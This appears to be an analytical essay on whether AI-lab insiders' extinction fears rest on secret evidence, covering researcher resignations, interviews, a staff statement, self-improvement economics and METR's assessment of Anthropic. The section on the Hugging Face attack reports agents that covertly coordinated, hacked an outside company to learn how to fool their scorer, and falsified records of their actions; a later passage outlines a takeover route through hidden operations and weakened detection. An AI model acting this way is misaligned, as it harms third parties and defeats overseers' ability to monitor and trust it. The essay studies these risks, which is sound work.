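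Bahat's remark is second-hand, but it is useful because it describes people who used to be calm. Nothing in it suggests that they were reacting to secrets, and staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind presumably learned of the attack much as the public did. They may have understood its importance better than most readers because they work with similar models. If so, they became worried more because of their expertise than because they had access to inside information.

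Christiano used to expect AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that he wrote that he "now" believed rapid acceleration might lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

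Christiano's view may have changed less than this suggests. He already gave a 22 percent chance of AI takeover in 2023, and a "meaningful risk" need not be larger than that. The new part is how soon he thinks it could happen. He made the statement as he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so his reasons can't have come from serving on it. He may have learned something confidential in his earlier work as a government adviser, but he pointed to no such evidence.

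### No plan for superintelligence

Hubinger's main reason, the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, would hold even if progress had gone as he expected. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic's technical staff, gave a similar reason in posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). She wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of recursively self-improving AI, and that Coxon's view was common among her peers.

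Samuel Marks, their colleague at Anthropic, was more specific. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ..." (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Such methods may be good enough for a chatbot whose mistakes people can notice and correct, but they offer much less reassurance about a system whose work nobody can check.

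Wang has worked at two of the companies that would need a plan for superintelligence, but outsiders could already have guessed that no such plan exists. A company that had solved alignment for superintelligence would have strong reasons to announce it, because the news would calm regulators, investors and its own staff. Wang's testimony mainly rules out the possibility that a company is keeping a solution secret.

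Two employees could also agree on all the facts about the companies' approach to safety and disagree about whether it is a plan or a hope. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make future models safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended this idea in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. But he also called the race towards self-improving AI risky, and he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

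Turner has a more favourable view of the research. He holds a doctorate in alignment and helped develop steering vectors, a technique for changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he says technical alignment is going better than expected, but he still puts his p(doom) at 25 percent. Good news about alignment therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate of overall risk. Turner's estimate isn't clearly lower than Hubinger's "above 10 percent", which covers only extinction within the next decade.

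### Loss of trust in an employer

The reasons that depend most on private knowledge are about how companies behave. Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that OpenAI had given safety lower priority than new products. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time.

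Leike's complaint is a good example of inside knowledge, because outsiders could read OpenAI's promise but could not see how much computing power the team received. The complaint made OpenAI look less careful but didn't show that its models were more dangerous. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he evidently still thought safety research at a frontier company was worth doing.

Kokotajlo gave a more concrete example of conduct that outsiders could not see. He told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft at first denied this, but later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model without the board reviewing them first. An insider's claim about a particular event can be checked in this way, unlike a prediction that the company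 will behave irresponsibly.

People who left OpenAI more recently have also complained about its culture. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's product releases, said he quit because its "culture is broken". His criticism is notable because outsiders rely heavily on such reports. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left in 2024, had found that teams were becoming more isolated from one another and that it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. She said constant reorganisations at some AI companies make the problem worse, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

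Sharma's reasons are harder to assess. In his public resignation letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and several connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't describe an incident or estimate the risk from AI. The letter shows that a senior safety researcher was unhappy, but not whether he had seen anything that made catastrophe more likely.

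Turner was worried about extinction, but he resigned for another reason. Shapira reports that he left Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, because the contract lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner believed the company had broken the commitment Google made when it bought DeepMind. He was also disappointed that people known inside Google for caring about AI ethics had mostly not acted. After Coxon's post, he wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to think about how to stop that.

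Distrust of an employer should raise someone's estimate of the risk a great deal if they had expected that company to lead the field and behave well. It should raise the estimate less, or not at all, if they never trusted the company or if they think a more careful rival will build the most dangerous systems first.

### The race between companies

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned over the combination of pressure to win and models that were becoming harder to monitor. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

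He also told Axios that companies could be too afraid of their competitors, and that he had at times noticed what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. According to NDTV, he felt that the world was not on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models. By his reasoning, companies could race without having bad intentions. If each company thinks its rivals are more reckless and will continue anyway, it can persuade itself that stopping would make the world more dangerous.

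Irving thinks executives rely on this argument too much. He told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". In an interview with Tom Reed, he said fewer than ten people, including company heads, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China, could probably slow AI development if they agreed to. He complained that no chief executive wants to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally.

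Both men think the race is dangerous, but they disagree about how much a single company could do. Coxon came to believe that even a well-meaning company needs help from governments or its competitors. Irving wants governments to act too, but doesn't think companies should wait for them. The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is closer to the one Irving criticises. Two unnamed people who attended a recent staff meeting told The New York Times that Altman was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Two unnamed sources, possibly the same people, told the newspaper that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

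Outsiders can see most of this race in product launches and fundraising, so worrying about it takes little inside access.

### The Palisade interviews

In late September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, began publishing video interviews with insiders on frominside.ai. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The 12 interviewees had worked or still worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

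Irving gave the most striking estimate, comparing the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. He has probably had broader access than anyone else in the table, because he worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* describes an institute with about 100 technical experts that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. By the time of the Palisade interviews, he was chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution.

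This makes his estimate worth taking seriously, though it is hard to trace to anything he saw. He told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast", but his arguments for slowing down concern the people who make decisions about AI. He cited no confidential test result and gave no earlier figure to compare with the coin toss.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". This is a lower bound, so his actual estimate may be closer to Irving's 50 percent. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, gave no number. He described the labs as racing "kind of blindfolded" and said nobody knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or "maybe all dead". Kokotajlo said that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would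 control it.

The interviews can't show what a typical employee thinks. SMARTmania reports that Palisade warns about this on the site, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, and only one of the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, came from Anthropic. He had left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

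Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that one interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to distrust what she says because the lab pays her. The article also observes that the interviewees described the danger well but offered no common solution.

### What more than a thousand employees signed

The best evidence that concern extends beyond a few outspoken people is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan reported a total of more than 1,300 in early September.

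Many signatories hold senior positions, including Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The list therefore includes people who know about their companies' most advanced work, and some who have the power to slow their companies down.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, another signatory, described the request in his newsletter. The signatories want the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

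The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. People who want a halt now could sign, and so could people who never expect to use that ability but want it available in an emergency. Signing doesn't imply a particular p(doom) either, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, or who mainly fears economic upheaval, also has good reason to want a way to control the pace. To call all 1,300 signatories doomers is to read far too much into their signatures.

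The statement is also weak evidence of how much anyone's mind changed. Signatures came in the same month as the news of the Hugging Face attack, which may have persuaded many people to sign, but some had worried about AI for years. Nearly half of the July signatures came from Anthropic, so the list is not a reliable measure of how worried the industry is as a whole.

After Coxon resigned, six people told The New York Times that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Some researchers had also organised, including in a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Urging a pause is a clearer sign of alarm than signing a broad statement, but far fewer people have done so.

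### How much depends on secrets

Coxon's warning drew more than 100 million views, but he acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo. He pointed to progress that everyone had witnessed. Some of his colleagues were surprised only by the attention. In an internal Anthropic chat seen by The New York Times, one wrote "It's what we've all been saying" and another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

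He did tell many people for the first time that AI researchers take extinction seriously, but this was news about researchers' beliefs rather than about the models. Wang and Turner made it more credible that the fear is sincere when they confirmed what their colleagues think. But all these researchers could be relying on the same public incidents and arguments, so the two confirmations aren't new evidence that the fear is justified.

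Coxon and Hubinger also fear future systems more than present ones. Axios summarised the warnings as being about technology that was improving faster than insiders had thought possible and would soon improve itself. Secret knowledge of an existing model could help insiders forecast this, for instance by showing how much research the model already does. But it could not show what goals a much more capable successor would have or whether people could stop it.

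In these cases, the secrets that people described mostly concern company conduct, such as the shortage of computing power on Leike's team and the early test in India. This fits Shlegeris' view that employees' advantage over outsiders is larger in knowing how companies behave than in knowing what their models can do.

It is hard to judge from public statements how much secret information influenced insiders, because they can give only the reasons that their contracts and consciences allow. Hubinger, for example, might have been influenced by a confidential experiment but cited a published report because he was free to do so. The public record therefore shows that someone could reach these conclusions without secrets, but it can't rule out that secrets played a part.

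Stronger signs that unreleased models were worrying people came in November. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, Wright (2026) reports that employees of the two companies feared their internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to be released safely, and that some had begun to suspect their leaders were too focused on winning the race to care. Wright summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with people familiar with the debates.

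If these accounts are accurate, some insiders now have a reason for worry that depends on systems the public can't examine. But the sources were anonymous, and a general fear that a model is too powerful to release is hard to evaluate because it could refer to hacking, weapons design or a loss of human control, only some of which could plausibly lead to extinction. Outsiders would need to know what the model did, and in what circumstances, before deciding how far to share the fear.

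### Insiders who did not move

Not everyone with inside information thinks the risk is high. Wright reports that some researchers at the two companies still believe humanity will always be able to outsmart and control its models, however powerful they become. Others think AI has crossed a critical threshold and want to halt all new training. The optimists are unnamed and have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have seen the same tests as their alarmed colleagues.

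The disagreement still counts against the idea that anyone who sees the latest models becomes terrified. If one piece of secret evidence were decisive, experienced researchers who knew about it should mostly agree. They could more easily disagree about suggestive evidence, such as a model behaving well in most tests and alarmingly in a few.

According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic claim that more powerful models seem to be better at following users' intentions most of the time. If that pattern continued, greater capability would bring some extra safety. But the executives concede that when a more powerful model does depart from those intentions, the consequences can be more severe. Total risk would fall only if failures became rarer faster than they became more harmful, and the pattern might break once models are capable enough to hide their failures.

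Other insiders are worried but don't go as far as predicting extinction. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he did not know his probability of "literal extinction". He thought AI could go badly in a number of ways, and that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity would be lucky to avoid them all.

People who stay at a company may also be worried. SMARTmania reports that Nanda, who signed the *Right to Warn* letter by name in 2024, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risks. Hubinger remains at Anthropic and thinks the company is trying its best. Christiano joined OpenAI's board to reduce the danger while stating that OpenAI was not on track to do so. A safety researcher who puts the risk at 50 percent can sensibly stay if they think it would be 51 percent without them. Coxon left the industry and urged other researchers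 to consider whether to keep working quietly or demand different conditions.

The hardest insiders to learn about are those who saw confidential material and kept working much as before. Several such researchers told Shlegeris that secret information had not changed their views much. But someone who has not changed their mind has no resignation to announce and little reason to record a video. OpenAI and Google each employ thousands of people who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and they may have disagreed with it, feared the consequences of signing, or never heard of it.

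## How does the argument from inside evidence to high risk run?

Worried insiders seldom set out their whole case in one place. Hubinger stresses the missing plan for alignment, Coxon the race between companies, and Christiano the pace of progress. Together, their reasons make up an argument in six steps:

1. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.
2. Better AI could therefore speed up the creation of still better AI, so that progress feeds on itself.
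3. Systems far more capable than people could follow quickly.
4. Nobody knows a method that would keep such systems aligned.
5. Companies in a race will not stop in time.
6. Humanity could therefore lose control for good.

People can accept some of these steps and reject others. An engineer who expects AI to improve itself within two years may still be calm if they think alignment will be manageable. Inside evidence is also far more useful for judging the early steps than the later ones.

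### How much research AI already does

Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code in 2026, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that each person also produced eight times as much code. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they are public.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, calculated which speedups could explain the eightfold rise in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). If code is of little use without other research work, researchers would move most of the time they saved to that other work. To write eight times as much code in less time, they must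 have become at least 23 times faster at coding, and each would get 2.75 times as much done overall. If extra code can replace most other work, researchers would spend nearly twice as long coding, and would need to write only 4.2 times as much per hour. Kwa thinks coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic achieves. The company as a whole may gain less, since its researchers share a limited supply of chips.

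AI is also getting better at deciding what to try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by its models and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

AI agents, models that work through a task on a computer by themselves, have been less impressive at finding new improvements. METR tried six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. The test was hard, because contestants had presumably already found the easy improvements. But experts have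 also spent years working on frontier companies' own training methods, so the result may be some evidence about real research too.

Insiders can see how their companies use models that nobody else has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research there but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The first step of the argument is therefore well supported, and outsiders could have accepted it without confidential information. Even people with full access are much less certain about the size of the effect.

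### When progress feeds on itself

AI could do a large share of research without setting off a sustained cycle in which each round of improvements makes the next easier to produce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI involvement doesn't by itself demonstrate such a cycle.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short METR note about the longer paper of the same name, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) explain that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others use it only for progress that needs no humans. They prefer to ask whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no researchers or chips.

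In the simplest case, AI does all of the research. Progress then speeds up by itself if doubling research effort yields more than one doubling of software capability, and fades if it yields less than one.

Suppose that software twice as good does research twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes a year. Later improvements are usually harder to find. If the second doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, the improved software finishes it in nine months. If it takes three times as much work, the software needs 18 months. The table continues this invented example, with the work growing by the same factor at each doubling.

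| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings of software per doubling of research effort | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 1.7 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | About 0.6 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI companies have so far supplied that effort by hiring people and buying chips. For AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, better AI would have to supply enough of that effort instead.

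At present AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer condition:

return to research × extra research effort from better models × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1 because, by the estimates they use, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency means that the same capability takes a third of the computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition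 if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9 percent a point, so the loop was not yet strong enough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

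The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own impressions and is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Their result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. They assume a threefold improvement a year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold while research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Research effort may have grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown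 100-fold in six months.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. Insiders who can see these figures have an advantage over outsiders, though ordinary employees may not know them either.

### Limits of computing power and data

A loop that is strong enough at first can still weaken. The most common objection is that automated researchers would run out of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If good ideas have to be tested before they are useful, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a company can't benefit from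 them fully until it has more chips.

Data might also run short. Some apparent gains from better algorithms come from better data, and a company can remove the low-quality text from its training data only once. But it can keep making new practice tasks for its models, and AI might help design them, so data may limit progress less than this suggests.

Progress could also stall because AI helps with only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing power needed for that step, the run would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. This would produce a growth spurt followed by a slowdown. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging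 ones. If agents can find only the easier improvements, their early successes are a poor guide to what they will find next.

Whitfill and Cunningham don't consider the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a reason to take the second step seriously, but it is much weaker than a prediction that the acceleration will happen.

### Well-specified and messy tasks

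Even a real acceleration might not produce systems far better than people at everything. Companies can most easily train and test AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Many other tasks have unclear goals and no quick way to tell whether the work is good.

According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, agents can already do some extremely well-specified software tasks that would take a person more than a hundred hours. But in a study included in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintained the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests.

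Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. A company could end up with AI that is superhuman at making training cheaper but mediocre at managing a factory or judging what a rival government will do. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect AI to change the world slowly, because it is difficult to put to use.

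One reply to this objection is that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn new skills from very little experience, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress. Another is that a system need not be good at everything to be dangerous. Hacking, for example, is closer to the well-specified kind of task, since an attacker can usually tell whether it got in.

Insiders can try unreleased models on their own messy work, but outsiders may find progress increasingly hard to follow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Still, neither insiders nor outsiders have observed a system far more capable than people at everything, so the third step remains a forecast.

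### Why alignment might fail

The theoretical case for the fourth step is old and public. Growiec and Prettner begin with the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, since a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources will usually help the system achieve whatever goal it has. Developers can't write down everything people value, so they train AI on substitutes, such as ratings or test scores, and a powerful system may find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Training may also leave a system with different goals from the ones its developers rewarded. If a system takes control before anyone notices the fault, developers won't get a chance to correct it and try again.

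These arguments give reasons to expect alignment to fail by default, but they don't establish that it is impossible. How much weight the reasons deserve depends on whether real systems behave as the theory predicts. Tests should help show this, but models are learning to recognise them. In work published in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

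### The Hugging Face attack

The best-documented evidence from outside such tests is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They assigned one another work and looked for general ways to cheat. By 11 July about 700 of them had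 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company unrelated to their task. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was out of scope but took part anyway.

When the agents attacked Hugging Face, they had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't put this check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

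The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

The investigation has limits. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators write that they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish for companies to keep inviting outside researchers affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The main facts still seem solid, because OpenAI had little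 reason to let outsiders exaggerate them.

The attack supports the claim that current training can produce capable agents that pursue a score in ways their developers never intended, cooperate to do it and try to hide the evidence. It does not show that the agents wanted to harm people, take power or survive beyond the test. They hacked a company, but defeating every human attempt to stop them would take far more ability. They also succeeded partly because OpenAI isolated the test poorly, which people know how to fix.

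Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that the incident felt more than 50 percent of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed them more and more work. If governments and armies came to depend on the same AI systems, the agents could eventually seize power.

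Cotra saw more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, so her surprise deserves attention. But "more than 50 percent of the way" is an impression, since nobody knows the full distance. The route she describes also depends on several things that have not happened, including agents that plan for the long term and a company that fails to notice them for months.

One reader of her essay suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This explanation is plainer than calling the agents rogue, but it is not especially reassuring, because in the theoretical argument, too, a system can become dangerous without hostility. It needs only a goal and enough ability to remove whatever is in the way.

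The crucial unknown is why the agents behaved like this. The behaviour would be much less worrying if it came from a fault in one model's training than if it came from the methods that every company uses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that, to find the cause, independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI's staff can look at such evidence now. If any confidential information ought to change an outsider's view of alignment a great deal, it is probably this evidence.

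### Why companies might not stop

If companies stopped when they reached systems they couldn't align, the fourth step would lead to a long delay rather than a catastrophe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

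Anthropic continued to speed up while its chief executive made this appeal. That is consistent with his request, which was for the whole industry to slow down, but it shows that a general wish to slow down changes little by itself. McCandlish's defense of Anthropic's decision to withhold much of METR's evidence is another sign of the pressure. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster.

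Growiec and Prettner think competition affects the users of AI too. A business that insists on human decisions will lose customers to one that lets a faster and cheaper AI decide, and an army faces even stronger pressure to let AI decide. People could hand over control bit by bit, each with a good reason, without any company deciding to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

Politics may interrupt the race even if companies don't. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They think even small obstacles to selling AI could reduce the revenue that pays for more chips. Insiders know what their leaders say in meetings and may be able to guess which leaders would stop, but not what governments will do.

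### From lost control to extinction

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that fully builds its own successors "might increase the risks" of people losing control. The argument for catastrophe also depends on that loss being permanent. Growiec and Prettner expect it to be, because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's, so people who fell behind would keep falling further behind.

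Their argument depends on AI becoming better than people at every economically valuable task. A system that fell short of this would still need humans to build chips, repair power stations and deliver parts, which would give people some leverage over it. A system that escaped early might therefore cause a disaster but be unable to keep control afterwards.

Extinction requires still more. Growiec and Prettner describe one system that kills everyone soon after it takes over, and another that does so much later, after it learns something new or gains a new ability. A reader of Cotra's essay asked which mechanism she had in mind, and listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, robots and superhuman persuasion, among others. They doubted that most would be available within six months. Cotra's later explanation describes how agents might seize power, but not why they would then kill everyone.

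Some commentators pass over these steps quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed METR's finding about Anthropic and wrote that if self-improvement came this fast, it would probably kill everyone. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that it might go well. But METR measured how fast models were improving, and predicting extinction from that also requires beliefs about alignment, politics and what a powerful system would do.

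### What the numbers do

A simple calculation with invented probabilities shows how much those beliefs matter. Each probability assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Event | Starting estimate | After inside news about speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people arrives soon through self-improvement | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nobody manages to align it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Companies and governments don't stop in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
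| People lose control for good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All four** | **3%** | **6%** |

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06

An employee who learns that research is accelerating might reasonably double the first estimate, which would raise the total from 3 to only 6 percent. Even if the employee became certain that such AI was coming soon, the total would be 10 percent. That is the risk of losing control. The risk of extinction would be lower, at 5 percent if extinction followed in half of those cases. For someone with these views about alignment and politics, news about speed alone could not raise the estimate to Hubinger's "above 10 percent."

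Two people can therefore see the same confidential chart and still disagree widely about the danger. Suppose the chart makes both of them certain that progress will be fast, but one puts each of the last three probabilities at 0.9 and the other puts each at 0.2. The first would estimate the risk of catastrophe at 73 percent, and the second at just under 1 percent.

News about speed can also affect the other estimates, because faster progress leaves less time for alignment research and for governments to act. If the employee raised the chance of failed alignment to 0.5 and the chance that nobody stops in time to 0.6, the total would rise from 6 percent to 9. This adjustment is sensible, but its size is a matter of judgment, because measurements of how fast models are improving don't show how many months alignment would take or how quickly a frightened government would act.

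The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that don't begin with rapid self-improvement. People might, for instance, gradually hand over control to systems that improved at an ordinary pace. Someone who takes such routes seriously should add the risk from them separately, and a chart of accelerating research would be little reason to change that addition.

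## What did outside evaluators conclude once they saw confidential data?

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports that drew on confidential data from Anthropic. In one, it estimated how fast the company's models were improving and how much AI contributed to that speed. In the other, it compared Anthropic's public statements on the subject in August with what the company had written in private.

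These reports are the closest thing so far to a test of whether inside information makes people more worried, because METR's staff saw Anthropic's confidential data without changing employers. Most of those who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but they did not estimate the chance of extinction.

### What METR saw

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics that the evaluators and Anthropic had agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones.

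According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, records of how much more efficient its algorithms had become, and the computing power it used for training. It also shared headcounts, staff surveys, the amount of code that teams produced, spending on AI agents, documents about research that AI had done on its own, and forecasts of how a future model would score. In a small number of cases, it withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

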